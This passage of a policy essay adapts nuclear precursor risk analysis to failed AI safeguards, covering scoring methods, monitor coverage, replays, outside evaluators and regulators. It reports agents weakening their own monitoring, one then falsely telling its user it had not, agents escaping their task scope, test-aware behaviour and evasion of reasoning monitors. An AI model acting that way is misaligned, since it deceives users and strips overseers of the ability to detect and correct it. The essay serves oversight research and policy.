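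This objection is weaker than it looks, because a reporting rule only needs a baseline for the day of the failure. A dated safety case or list of safeguards can supply one, even if the developer replaces that document a month later. The four functions in the sample wording also change much more slowly than the safeguards that perform them. For example, a monitor introduced next year will still have to detect actions outside the task.

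Frequent change is a good reason for the rule. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and kept it as the models became more capable. A requirement to repeat the analysis for each new model would have made someone review that decision before the July test, and skipping the analysis would have been reportable.

A more serious problem is that the AI developer would write its own baseline, whereas the NRC approves a plant's Technical Specifications as part of its license. A developer that promised very little would seldom fall short. At a minimum, the law would have to require measurable limits for each function.

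The skeptic is also partly right about tests. Unlike a pump, an AI model can sometimes recognize a test, and may behave better as a result. In the simulated hacking tasks, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a check on whether it would stay within its limits) in only 2 percent of runs. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at noticing the test. Developers can still directly measure the performance of safeguards outside the model, such as access limits and shutdown. But a passing score for training may mean little unless the developer can also show that the model did not recognize the test, so a drafter should be reluctant to let any safety function depend on training alone.

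## Scoring an AI precursor

Once developers report failed safeguards, someone has to decide which reports to examine first. NRC analysts can rank reports because they have a risk model of every plant. A comparable AI score would need a defined end state, the event sequences that lead to it, how often those sequences start, the failure probability of each safeguard, the exposure time, and how the failures depend on one another.

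AI developers can often establish the exposure time from their logs and measure some of the rates. The other inputs are much weaker. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art in risk modeling is, although the EU's code of practice tells developers to use it.

### The end state and the routes to it

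The end states used in published work differ widely in severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". That has not happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses a far milder end state, scope escape, which is any effect outside what the operator approved. Scope escapes happen often enough to study, but their frequency is a poor guide to that of permanent loss of control.

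An analyst scoring failed safeguards needs an end state in between. The one suggested earlier for a reporting rule would work, in which an AI system keeps acting outside its task and its operators cannot stop it within an hour.

The sequences are harder to model. According to Jackson and colleagues, classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is a poor assumption for language models working in open-ended environments. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In its method, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of access, and of the areas of society the system could affect. They then trace chains of events forward from a capability and backward from a harm. This gives broad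 coverage, but an analyst with a report about one broken monitor needs a much narrower chain.

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a narrower model after the Hugging Face breach. It has five steps: an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, gets out of its test environment, gains usable access to another system, keeps that access long enough to act, and escapes detection. This is in effect one branch of an event tree, and analysts could add a branch after each new kind of incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which language models read incident reports and proposed causes for a fault tree, which could speed up the work. Like the NRC's models, an event tree built this way would still miss any route that no incident had revealed.

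### How often agents try

For an AI system, the initiating event would often be an agent's attempt to do something harmful outside its task. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts 698 separate incidents of scheming or related behavior in public reports from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, or roughly 1,700 a year. Each scored at least 5 out of 9 for severity, one scored 8, and none scored 9. Nobody knows how many agent runs these incidents came from or how many similar ones went unreported, so the count can't be turned into a rate for any one developer.

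Developers can get better estimates from their own records. OpenAI, for example, monitors the coding agents its employees use, according to AI News. Reactor operators needed decades to record enough losses of outside power for a good estimate, while a large developer may collect millions of agent runs in a few weeks. However, a monitor counts only the attempts it detects, and Bouke points out that the estimated rate will be too low if agents conceal some attempts.

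The rate also depends heavily on the task. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their approved scope about 47 times as often on tasks that none of them solved as on tasks they did solve. An average over all tasks would therefore badly understate the risk from an agent working on an impossible task.

The chance of an escape also depends on how many tries an agent is allowed. Suppose that on each try an agent has a 1 percent chance of escaping its scope and a 1 percent chance of finishing the job, and that it stops after either. It escapes about 9 percent of the time with a limit of ten tries and about 43 percent of the time with a limit of 100, although its behavior on any one try is the same. A developer that measures an escape rate under one limit can't simply apply it under another.

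In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from short tests which models are most prone to harmful attempts. They used 29 tests to measure a model's misaligned motives, capacity to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three results. They then ran 13 models through 400 longer simulated cases, and counted a failure when a model achieved the harmful aim and an AI monitor missed it.

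The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation. Some agreement was to be expected because the researchers built each scenario around the traits the tests measured. The score may still help a regulator decide which models to watch, but it doesn't give the number of attempts per year that a precursor score needs.

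### How often safeguards fail, and for how long

Planted test cases can show how often a monitor misses an attempt, but a monitor can also fail in other ways. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's customer documentation, the company's system monitors some kinds of requests and can stop them automatically, monitors others without stopping them, and doesn't cover one kind at all. OpenAI also warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitoring flags it.

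An analyst would need to know how often the monitor covers the agent's activity, how often it detects a covered attempt, and how often the alert comes in time to stop it. If these rates were, hypothetically, 90, 90 and 80 percent, the monitor would stop only about 65 percent of attempts, even though a developer could truthfully advertise a 90 percent detection rate.

Published incidents are a poor source for these probabilities. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, the agent's environment allowed an effect outside the approved scope. Attempts that hit a working barrier seldom make the news, so this 91 percent is not the rate at which access limits fail. To estimate that rate, developers would have to record the blocked attempts too. Bouke also checked 102 published safety evaluations of agents, and none reported everything needed to estimate how often agents try, stop and succeed.

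Exposure time is usually the easiest input to establish, because computers log when a program stopped and restarted. It is difficult to establish when the fault lies in the AI model, because the fault may have existed for as long as the model has been in use.

### Ten days without monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehavior. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents were doing routine software work, considered whether to preserve the monitoring, and took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) adds that neither agent was attacking anything, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which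 agents launched software without monitoring.

A simplified case of this kind, with invented numbers, shows how a score would work. Suppose a company's agents make two harmful attempts a year. Monitoring misses one attempt in 10, access limits fail to stop one in 20, and the staff's emergency response fails one time in five. With all three safeguards in operation, the expected frequency of loss of control is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.002 per year.

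Suppose an agent turns off the monitoring and nobody notices for ten days. During that time the frequency is 2 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.02 per year, which is 0.018 above the baseline. Multiplying the difference by 10/365 gives an added probability of about 4.9×10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000. The method is the same as for the failed diesel generator.

This assumes the emergency response works as well as before, which is doubtful because staff can't respond to something they don't know about. If they rely entirely on the monitor's alerts, the response fails every time during the outage. The ten days then add 2.7×10⁻³, more than five times as much. In one of the October cases, according to Zorz, the monitor kept recording its findings but no one received an alert. A developer that checked only whether the monitor was running would have found nothing wrong.

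### One disposition behind several failures

An agent caused the outage, but the calculation so far treats it as if a power cut had. The agent's reason for causing it could change the score enormously. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not determined whether its agents had followed instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

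If the agent in the example merely misread an instruction, the original inputs may still be reasonable. If it has a disposition to escape oversight, that disposition might lead it to make 20 harmful attempts a year and to use methods that get past the access limits half the time.

| Invented input | Everything works | Monitoring off, instruction misread | Monitoring off, disposition to escape oversight |
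|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per year | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that monitoring fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that access limits fail | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the response fails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected losses of control per year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Added by ten days | None | 4.9×10⁻⁴ | 0.055 |

The score in the last column is about 110 times higher, even though monitoring was off for the same ten days and no harm occurred in either case. For the diesel generators, the analyst's judgment about a shared cause changed the score by only a factor of seven.

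Independence is a fairly safe assumption for many reactor faults. A loose fastener in a relief valve doesn't cause a hurricane, so an analyst can estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them. An AI agent, however, can cause both the harmful attempt and the failure of the safeguard meant to stop it. If an agent turns off its monitor, that is also evidence about the other inputs, including how often the agent is likely to attempt something harmful and how well the remaining safeguards would hold against it.

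The timing of the attempts may also depend on whether the monitoring is on. Suppose the agent still makes only two attempts a year, but makes both while the monitoring is off. The ten days then add about 0.02, about 40 times the original score. The length of the outage would hardly matter, because an hour without monitoring might be enough for both attempts. There is some evidence that the state of a safeguard affects what agents do. Bouke cites an experiment with 1,800 agent runs in which out-of-scope effects appeared only when constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity to act.

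The disposition would remain after the monitoring was turned back on. The agent in the last column would still cause an expected 0.2 losses of control a year, a hundred times the baseline. Over 90 days of normal operation, that adds about 0.049 expected losses of control, nearly as much as the ten days without monitoring. For a flaw in the model, the exposure time should run from the day the developer started using the model until the day the developer fixes or withdraws it.

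An analyst who doesn't know which explanation is right can weight the two scores by the probability of each explanation. If there is a 1 percent chance that the agent has the worse disposition, the combined score is about 1.0×10⁻³, double the original. If the chance is 10 percent, the score is 5.9×10⁻³, twelve times the original. In the 10 percent case, averaging the inputs before calculating the score would mean using 3.8 attempts a year and a 9.5 percent failure rate for access limits, which gives only 1.9×10⁻³. That is too low by a factor of three, because averaging ignores the fact that the high attempt rate and the weak access limits occur together.

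The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) could represent this. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which one cause can affect several later events. In their work on cyberattacks, for instance, the attacker's skill can affect many steps of an attack. For the October cases, the shared cause would be the agent's disposition. The network would combine the probabilities correctly, but somebody would still have to supply the probability of the disposition and its effect on each safeguard. Murray and colleagues have tested their method most extensively on cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline without AI to start from.

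Dependence also makes it hard to add up the risk from many copies of a model. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of escaping their scope. If they are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 63 percent. If the dependence is unknown, Bouke's bounds put that chance anywhere from 1 percent, when the agents all escape together or not at all, to 100 percent.

A second AI system isn't necessarily an independent check. In both October cases, according to Zorz, the agent had passed work to a second agent, which went along with the change, though one of the two had at first warned against it. If a developer uses copies of one model to do the work, review it and monitor it, a single flaw could affect all three jobs.

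The model's alignment causes a similar difficulty. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as calling "the underlying alignment of the model" its main means of reducing harm from misalignment in large external deployments. Alignment already reduces the number of attempts, so an analyst who also counted it as a separate safeguard would count it twice.

### Bands, counts, experts and replays

A regulator could avoid most of this arithmetic by sorting reports into ordered bands. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an agent took, from level 0, where it did only what its user asked, to level 6, where it might send data to an outsider and then delete the record. Software can apply the scale to an agent's logs by fixed rules, so two analysts should get the same answer. Bands can also determine the response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes three classes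 of response in proportion to an incident's severity.

Such scales work well for ranking actions but less well for ranking precursors, which may involve no harmful action. OpenAI did not give either October case its highest severity level, the only one that immediately pages its security team. That is understandable if the level reflects the harm done or the immediate danger, but it would be a mistake if the level were meant to reflect how much worse things could have become without monitoring.

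Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this by rating likelihood as well as severity. Their method has six levels of harm and nine of likelihood, from more than one in 10 to less than one in a trillion. A table combines the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method uses the highest estimate. This is sensible for a safety assessment, but a regulator that ranked reports by their highest estimates might find most of them near the top.

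Counting the remaining safeguards is quicker, and an engineer can often do it within hours without estimating any probabilities. The outage in the example leaves the access limits and the emergency response, so the count is two. It falls to one if the response depends on the monitor's alerts, and to zero if the agent also knows a way past the access limits. However, the count treats strong and weak safeguards alike, and the analyst has to be strict about independence. A reasonable rule would be to count only safeguards that could work without the failed one and without the model's cooperation.

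Experts can supply estimates where there are no records. Murray and colleagues have each expert give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level. The experts then discuss their estimates and revise them. To test a cybersecurity reviewer, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but cybersecurity experts can draw on many past attacks, while nobody has experience of a full loss of control. Building one risk model this way can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, which may be acceptable for a model but is too slow for sorting a week's reports.

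AI models can make such estimates much faster, and Murray and colleagues have tried this too. But agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a panel of leading models largely agreed with the fixed rules but shared a blind spot for chains of actions that grow more severe.

Replaying the incident is the most promising of these methods when an agent caused the failure. The developer restarts the agent many times from just before it acted and counts how often it does the same thing, which comes close to measuring a conditional probability. In AISI's replays of the July attack, for example, the agent attacked in 25 runs out of 25, which implies a true rate of at least 89 percent in that situation, with 95 percent confidence. When it was instructed not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25, which is consistent with a true rate of about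 3 to 31 percent.

OpenAI plans to use replays, paired tests and probes of the models' internal activity to find out why its agents weakened their monitoring. It has also used replays to check fixes. After it paused internal access to a long-running model earlier in 2026, it replayed the scenarios in which the model had misbehaved. According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, OpenAI found that the updated safeguards detected significantly more misaligned actions and that the remaining failures were of low severity.

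Replays can't show how often the dangerous situation arises, so a regulator would still need the developer's traffic records to estimate a yearly rate. Replays also work only for known situations.

Other methods are meant to explain a failure, not rank it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines two of them. One is to map who is supposed to control what and look for ways that control could become unsafe. The other is to look for hazards that build up through ordinary variation in people's work, without any particular part failing. The second seems well suited to one of the October cases, in which a firm instruction to keep the monitoring became looser as one agent handed the work to another. An analyst could learn a good deal from using it, but it wouldn't help them score the case.

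### False precision and the need to rank

Critics can fairly say that numerical AI scores are falsely precise. Ozer and colleagues simulated the five steps of their sequence 100,000 times for each of four sets of safeguards. An outside incident occurred in 2.498 percent of runs with weak controls, 1.868 percent with strong network isolation alone, 1.093 percent with strong monitoring alone, and 0.301 percent with strong controls of every kind. The interval around the first figure, 2.401 to 2.595 percent, reflects only the randomness of the simulation. Every input was an assumption, as they state, and there is no real-world frequency to compare with the results.

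They also changed all the model's coefficients at random by up to 25 percent, 300 times. Strong controls of every kind always came out best and weak controls always came out worst. This is limited reassurance, because the model could hardly have ranked them differently. The best case was stronger than the worst in all four kinds of control, and the changes could not make a helpful control harmful. Strong monitoring also did better than strong isolation, which is more interesting, but that depends on the assumed coefficients.

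Murray and colleagues argue the opposite. A prediction of a "significant" increase in risk is hard to prove wrong, but if an analyst predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, there is good reason to revise the model. This argument is strong for cyberattacks, which cause measurable losses every year. It is much weaker for loss of control, where an estimate of one in 2,000 could be wrong by a factor of a hundred for decades before anyone could tell from the record.

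A better argument for numerical scores is that a regulator with more reports than its staff can review will rank them somehow, and a written calculation is easier to criticize than an unstated impression. As with reactors, a ranking can also stay correct despite errors that affect every score alike. In the example, a 100-day outage caused by a faulty update scores ten times as high as a ten-day outage from the same cause, whether the agents make two attempts a year or 200.

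But a mistake about dependence can reverse a ranking. The 100-day outage scores 4.9×10⁻³. The outage that the agent caused scores a tenth of that if the agent misread an instruction, and eleven times as much if it has a disposition to escape oversight. Wide bands don't solve this, because the two possible scores for that outage are two bands apart even if each band covers a factor of ten.

A workable compromise would be to use numerical scores for ordinary failures, such as crashes, expired certificates and wrong settings, but publish them only as bands. If an AI system helped cause the failure, the regulator could automatically put the report in the top band until replays or other evidence established why the system acted as it did. The analyst would then publish a separate score for each plausible explanation. Some harmless mistakes would get too much attention at first, but that seems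 better than ranking reports by a guess about the agent's disposition.

### New models and behavior under test

Replacing a model changes several inputs to the score at once, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI says its alignment tests show that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to.

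In the invented example, suppose a new model makes one harmful attempt a year instead of two, but monitoring now misses three in 10 attempts instead of one in 10. The expected frequency of loss of control rises from 0.002 to 0.003 per year, even though the new model behaves better.

The same change lowers the score for an outage. Ten days without monitoring now add only 1.9×10⁻⁴, less than half the original figure, because the monitoring provided less protection to begin with. In general, a developer with poor safeguards will get lower scores for losing them. A regulator should therefore ask for the baseline as well as the increase, or developers with the weakest safeguards could appear to have the mildest incidents.

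Frequent replacement of models also leaves little time to collect evidence on each one. If a company uses a model for three months and observes no harmful attempts, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate is still 12 attempts a year. Figures from older models may not apply to a new one. When Huang and colleagues published their scores in November 2026, two of the models they had tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer their developers' latest. Failure rates for access limits and shutdown systems should stay valid somewhat longer, provided the new model is no better at defeating them. Replays also help, because a developer can test a new model in the situations where older ones misbehaved.

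Tests can fill some of the gaps, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and a test may not resemble real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. If a model attempts harmful actions a tenth as often in tests as in real work, every score that relies on the tested rate will be ten times too low. Analysts should therefore record which model version each input came from and whether it was observed in real use or only in a test.

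## Assigning who reports, who analyzes and who acts

When a safeguard fails at a US nuclear plant, the operator reports it, the Idaho National Laboratory screens the report, a branch of the NRC's research office scores it, and inspectors check how the plant responds. There are candidates for each of these jobs in AI, but in early December 2026 developers still did most of them themselves.

### Keeping the scorers apart from the licensers

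The ASP program began in an NRC office that analyzed operating data. When the Commission agreed in December 1998 to break up that office, it wrote in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1998) that the analysis must keep "a degree of independence" and in particular "remain independent of licensing functions".

The Commission wanted the analysis to improve plant safety and to test how well the agency's own programs worked. The second aim explains the condition, because licensing staff approve a plant's design and operating limits, and a high score may be evidence that they approved something they shouldn't have. At Davis-Besse, the staff who let the plant keep running in 2001 would have been poor judges of how dangerous that was.

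The analysts are only partly independent. According to the NRC, they should show a preliminary score to the reactor licensing office and the regional office before the operator gets its 30 days to comment. The licensing office sends the final analysis to the operator, and the NRC publishes it. Most of the 2024 scores were also colors taken from inspection findings by other parts of the agency.

A 2026 reorganization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not move the program. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) explains that the NRC can't abolish the research office, which exists by statute, but the Commission has wide latitude over what the office studies. The NRC now wants research ranked by its expected contribution to "critical licensing and oversight projects". A study that might embarrass the licensing office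 could rank low.

A precursor score doesn't require anyone to act. The operator gets the analysis so it can learn from it, and the NRC reports the most serious cases to Congress. To put a plant under closer supervision, the agency normally relies on inspection findings.

### What inspectors catch and what the colors trigger

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), they track equipment problems and planned work, and screen every LER. They also check samples of the operator's submitted performance data against its logs and maintenance records. Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. The 2024 Waterford precursor had no LER and came from inspectors instead.

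The engineering inspections find problems such as poor preventive maintenance, inadequate tests and weak control of design changes (Marzano, 2026, *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*). Most of these findings rate very low in significance because inspectors check how close equipment is to failing, and it usually hasn't failed yet. Counting serious findings is therefore a bad way to judge whether such inspections are worthwhile.

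The color of a finding largely determines what happens next. The operator has to correct a Green finding, but the NRC adds no oversight. A White finding normally moves the reactor into the second of five performance categories, which brings an extra inspection and follow-up on the repairs. A Yellow finding normally moves it to the third category and a Red finding to the fourth, with broader inspections at each step. A reactor in the fifth category must shut down, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

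Early in 2026 the Commission softened its treatment of White findings in two ways, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A White finding no longer counts toward the plant's category if the operator found the problem itself, which gives operators a reason to look for faults. Inspectors still follow up on these findings. The second change is harder to defend, because several White findings can no longer add up to move a plant from the second category to the third, even though overlapping faults can be far more dangerous together than separately.

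Right after a serious event, the NRC can send an inspection team based on a rough risk estimate, without waiting for a color rating. It can do so whether or not anyone at the plant made a mistake.

### The cut in inspection hours

On 6 February 2026, NRC staff proposed the largest change to this system since it began in 2000. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) would have cut routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

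| Type of inspection | Hours per year before | Hours per year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance data, problem-solving and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |

The staff argued that plants had improved much faster than inspection had shrunk. Precursors per year had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and reactors had tripped about half as often since 2020 as in the program's first five years. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent. The staff also found that several of the procedures they wanted to drop had revealed few problems.

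The reactor trip figures are good evidence because nobody can overlook a trip. But using the precursor count to justify less inspection is somewhat circular, since the count depends partly on how hard inspectors look.

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell called the comparison of inspection hours somewhat misleading, because inspection rose to nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012 before falling again, so plants improved during a period of heavier inspection. He also recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had become too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. The staff conceded that with fewer hours they might miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice declining performance.

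A companion change may matter more for studying precursors. Inspectors will now document a finding about a safety system only if it had an actual impact, such as making equipment inoperable. They will treat a loss of safety margin as minor if the equipment still works. A failed diesel generator would still appear in the public record, but early signs like those at Davis-Besse might not. A similar threshold kept those signs out of inspection reports from 2000. The staff also recommended spending fewer hours on checks for boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

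The Commission approved the plan on 25 March with changes, set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). It kept a team inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and less frequent. It also cut engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year, further than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted 175 hours a year. The Commission kept the 175-hour inspection but required it only once every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. Crowell and Marzano had both wanted it to stay annual.

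The new program took effect on 1 July 2026. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still put the total cut at 38 percent. The engineering change alone would reduce the proposed 1,245 hours to about 1,130, before adding back the team inspection. NRC staff plan to review the effects by December 2028.

### Who could fill these roles for AI

Developers will have to do most of the reporting, because often nobody else can see what their internal agents do. But whoever operates a system should have a duty to report, even if they didn't develop it, since AISI was running the agents in the July 2026 test that reached real people.

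A state office could do the screening. California's Cal OES mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, but it could hire a technical contractor for the job, as the NRC does.

Scoring incidents takes more expertise, and a national institute is the best candidate to do it. AISI did work similar to an ASP analyst's when it replayed the July attack many times and traced it to a flaw in Mythos 5. But the attack happened in AISI's own test, so AISI was also investigating itself. If an institute runs dangerous tests, someone else needs to score its accidents.

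Outside evaluators could serve as the inspectors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

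| Body | What it can see | Who can redact or withhold | Power to compel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES in California | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | The developer writes both | The state can seek fines |
| AISI in the UK | Models that developers let it test | Depends on its agreement with the developer | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | None |
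| Four assessors at OpenAI | What falls within each one's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | None |
| EU AI Office | Incident reports and information it demands | The provider writes the reports | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Anthropic's terms are the more generous of the two, at least for METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Because METR works with both companies, it might notice the same flaw in both developers' safeguards, if its agreements let its staff compare what they have seen.

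The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, since an examiner works for a regulator and a bank can't send one home. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. In that respect it is more like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses US plants and pushes them toward higher standards. Crowell values the institute's work as a complement to NRC inspection, not a replacement for it, but AI has no equivalent of NRC inspection.

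Evaluators who stay long at an AI company may also come to see things as their hosts do. The NRC tracks whether its resident inspectors have varied enough experience to remain objective (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*). Evaluators could reasonably face a similar check or serve fixed terms.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

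On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord is broader than its name suggests.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

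The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could spend that month learning how a company works, but the company could also use it to agree with the auditor on a scope that the standards then have to fit around. Auditors could check specific safeguards if the standards listed them with minimum performance levels. If the standards required only that a company have policies, a developer could pass an audit even if its monitoring had been down for a month.

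Nobody in this arrangement has legal power to make a company repair a safeguard. SB 53 allows fines but not an order to withdraw a model, and Governor Newsom's proposed emergency shutdown power is still only a recommendation. Even if it became law, a state with no milder option would probably hesitate to use it. The NRC's lower categories are useful because an extra inspection is a small enough burden to impose for a modest fault. An AI regulator could likewise start by requiring a developer with a badly degraded safeguard to admit an outside team within days.

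### Developers scoring their own failures

A developer has a reason to rate its own failures as mild. OpenAI itself rated both of the October cases, in which agents weakened their monitoring, below its highest severity level. Those ratings may have been right, but no outsider with equal access had to confirm them.

Nuclear operators also calculate their own risk, and the NRC uses some of their numbers. As a safeguard, the agency has its own model of every plant and determines the result itself. An operator can dispute that result, as the one at South Texas did.

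That remedy applies only in part, because no regulator has a model of a developer's safeguards, and building one would require internal data. In the meantime, an outside analyst could choose which incidents to replay and how many times, while the developer supplied the AI model and the computers. The developer should get a period to comment, as operators do, but should not be able to use it to redact the score.

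The NRC is moving toward more self-assessment by operators in one area. After the current three-year cycle, it will stop staging its own mock attacks on plants and will instead observe exercises that the operators run. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that this phases out an independent check that Congress required after the September 11 attacks. Anyone writing an AI rule should be wary of copying this arrangement, since a developer that designs the test attacks on its own monitor can easily design ones the monitor will catch.

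### Models replaced before the analysis is finished

A score that takes six months to produce is still useful for a relief valve that will be in service for decades, but an AI developer may have withdrawn a model by then. If a model is in service for three months, the 30-day comment period alone would take up a third of that time.

The NRC makes a rough estimate within days and calculates a careful score later. The rough estimate would also work well for AI. An AI regulator could count the remaining safeguards in the first week, give the developer a few days to correct factual errors, and decide whether to send anyone to investigate.

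The slower analysis can work for AI only if the evidence survives. A power plant keeps its broken pump, or at least the records of it, but a developer can delete a model along with its monitoring software and logs. A rule should require developers to preserve the model, software and logs for any reported incident until the analysis is complete. The analyst should then run the same replays on the replacement model, because a flaw in training may well affect it too. For most users, the replacement's result would matter more than the old model's score.

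### Secrecy, and too few companies to hide among

Some reports would be dangerous to publish in full. For example, a good account of how an agent got past its monitoring would also show how to do it again. The NRC deals with this problem by excluding security-related LERs from the ASP program.

For AI, that separation would remove many of the most important cases, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment is both a safety failure and a security failure. It would be better to publish part of every report. The public version could say which safeguard failed, how long it was down, what else was still working and what score the event received, but leave out the method. A public body should hold the full text and decide what to cut. Under the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer can redact, so a reader can't easily tell whether a missing passage would have helped an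 attacker or embarrassed the company.

Removing the developer's name would do little to hide its identity. SB 53 requires Cal OES to publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year from 2027, but only a handful of companies train models of the size the law covers. If a summary described an agent operating out of control on a government website, anyone who follows the industry could often guess which company had developed it.

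The NRC's precursor reports name the plant and the reactor, and operators still report events because the law requires it. Naming companies would also work for AI if reporting were compulsory. If it were voluntary, naming them would mostly punish those that report. OpenAI, which has published more incidents than it had to, would look worse than a rival that never searched its logs. The NRC's new treatment of White findings suggests a partial solution, in which a developer that finds and reports its own failed safeguard could avoid a penalty but would still have to accept a follow-up inspection.

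Individual employees are much easier to protect, because a large developer has thousands of them. Before arriving, NRC inspectors review open allegations about the areas they will inspect. Evaluators at an AI company could do the same with confidential tips from its staff, who may know a monitor has been failing long before anyone decides the failure is reportable.
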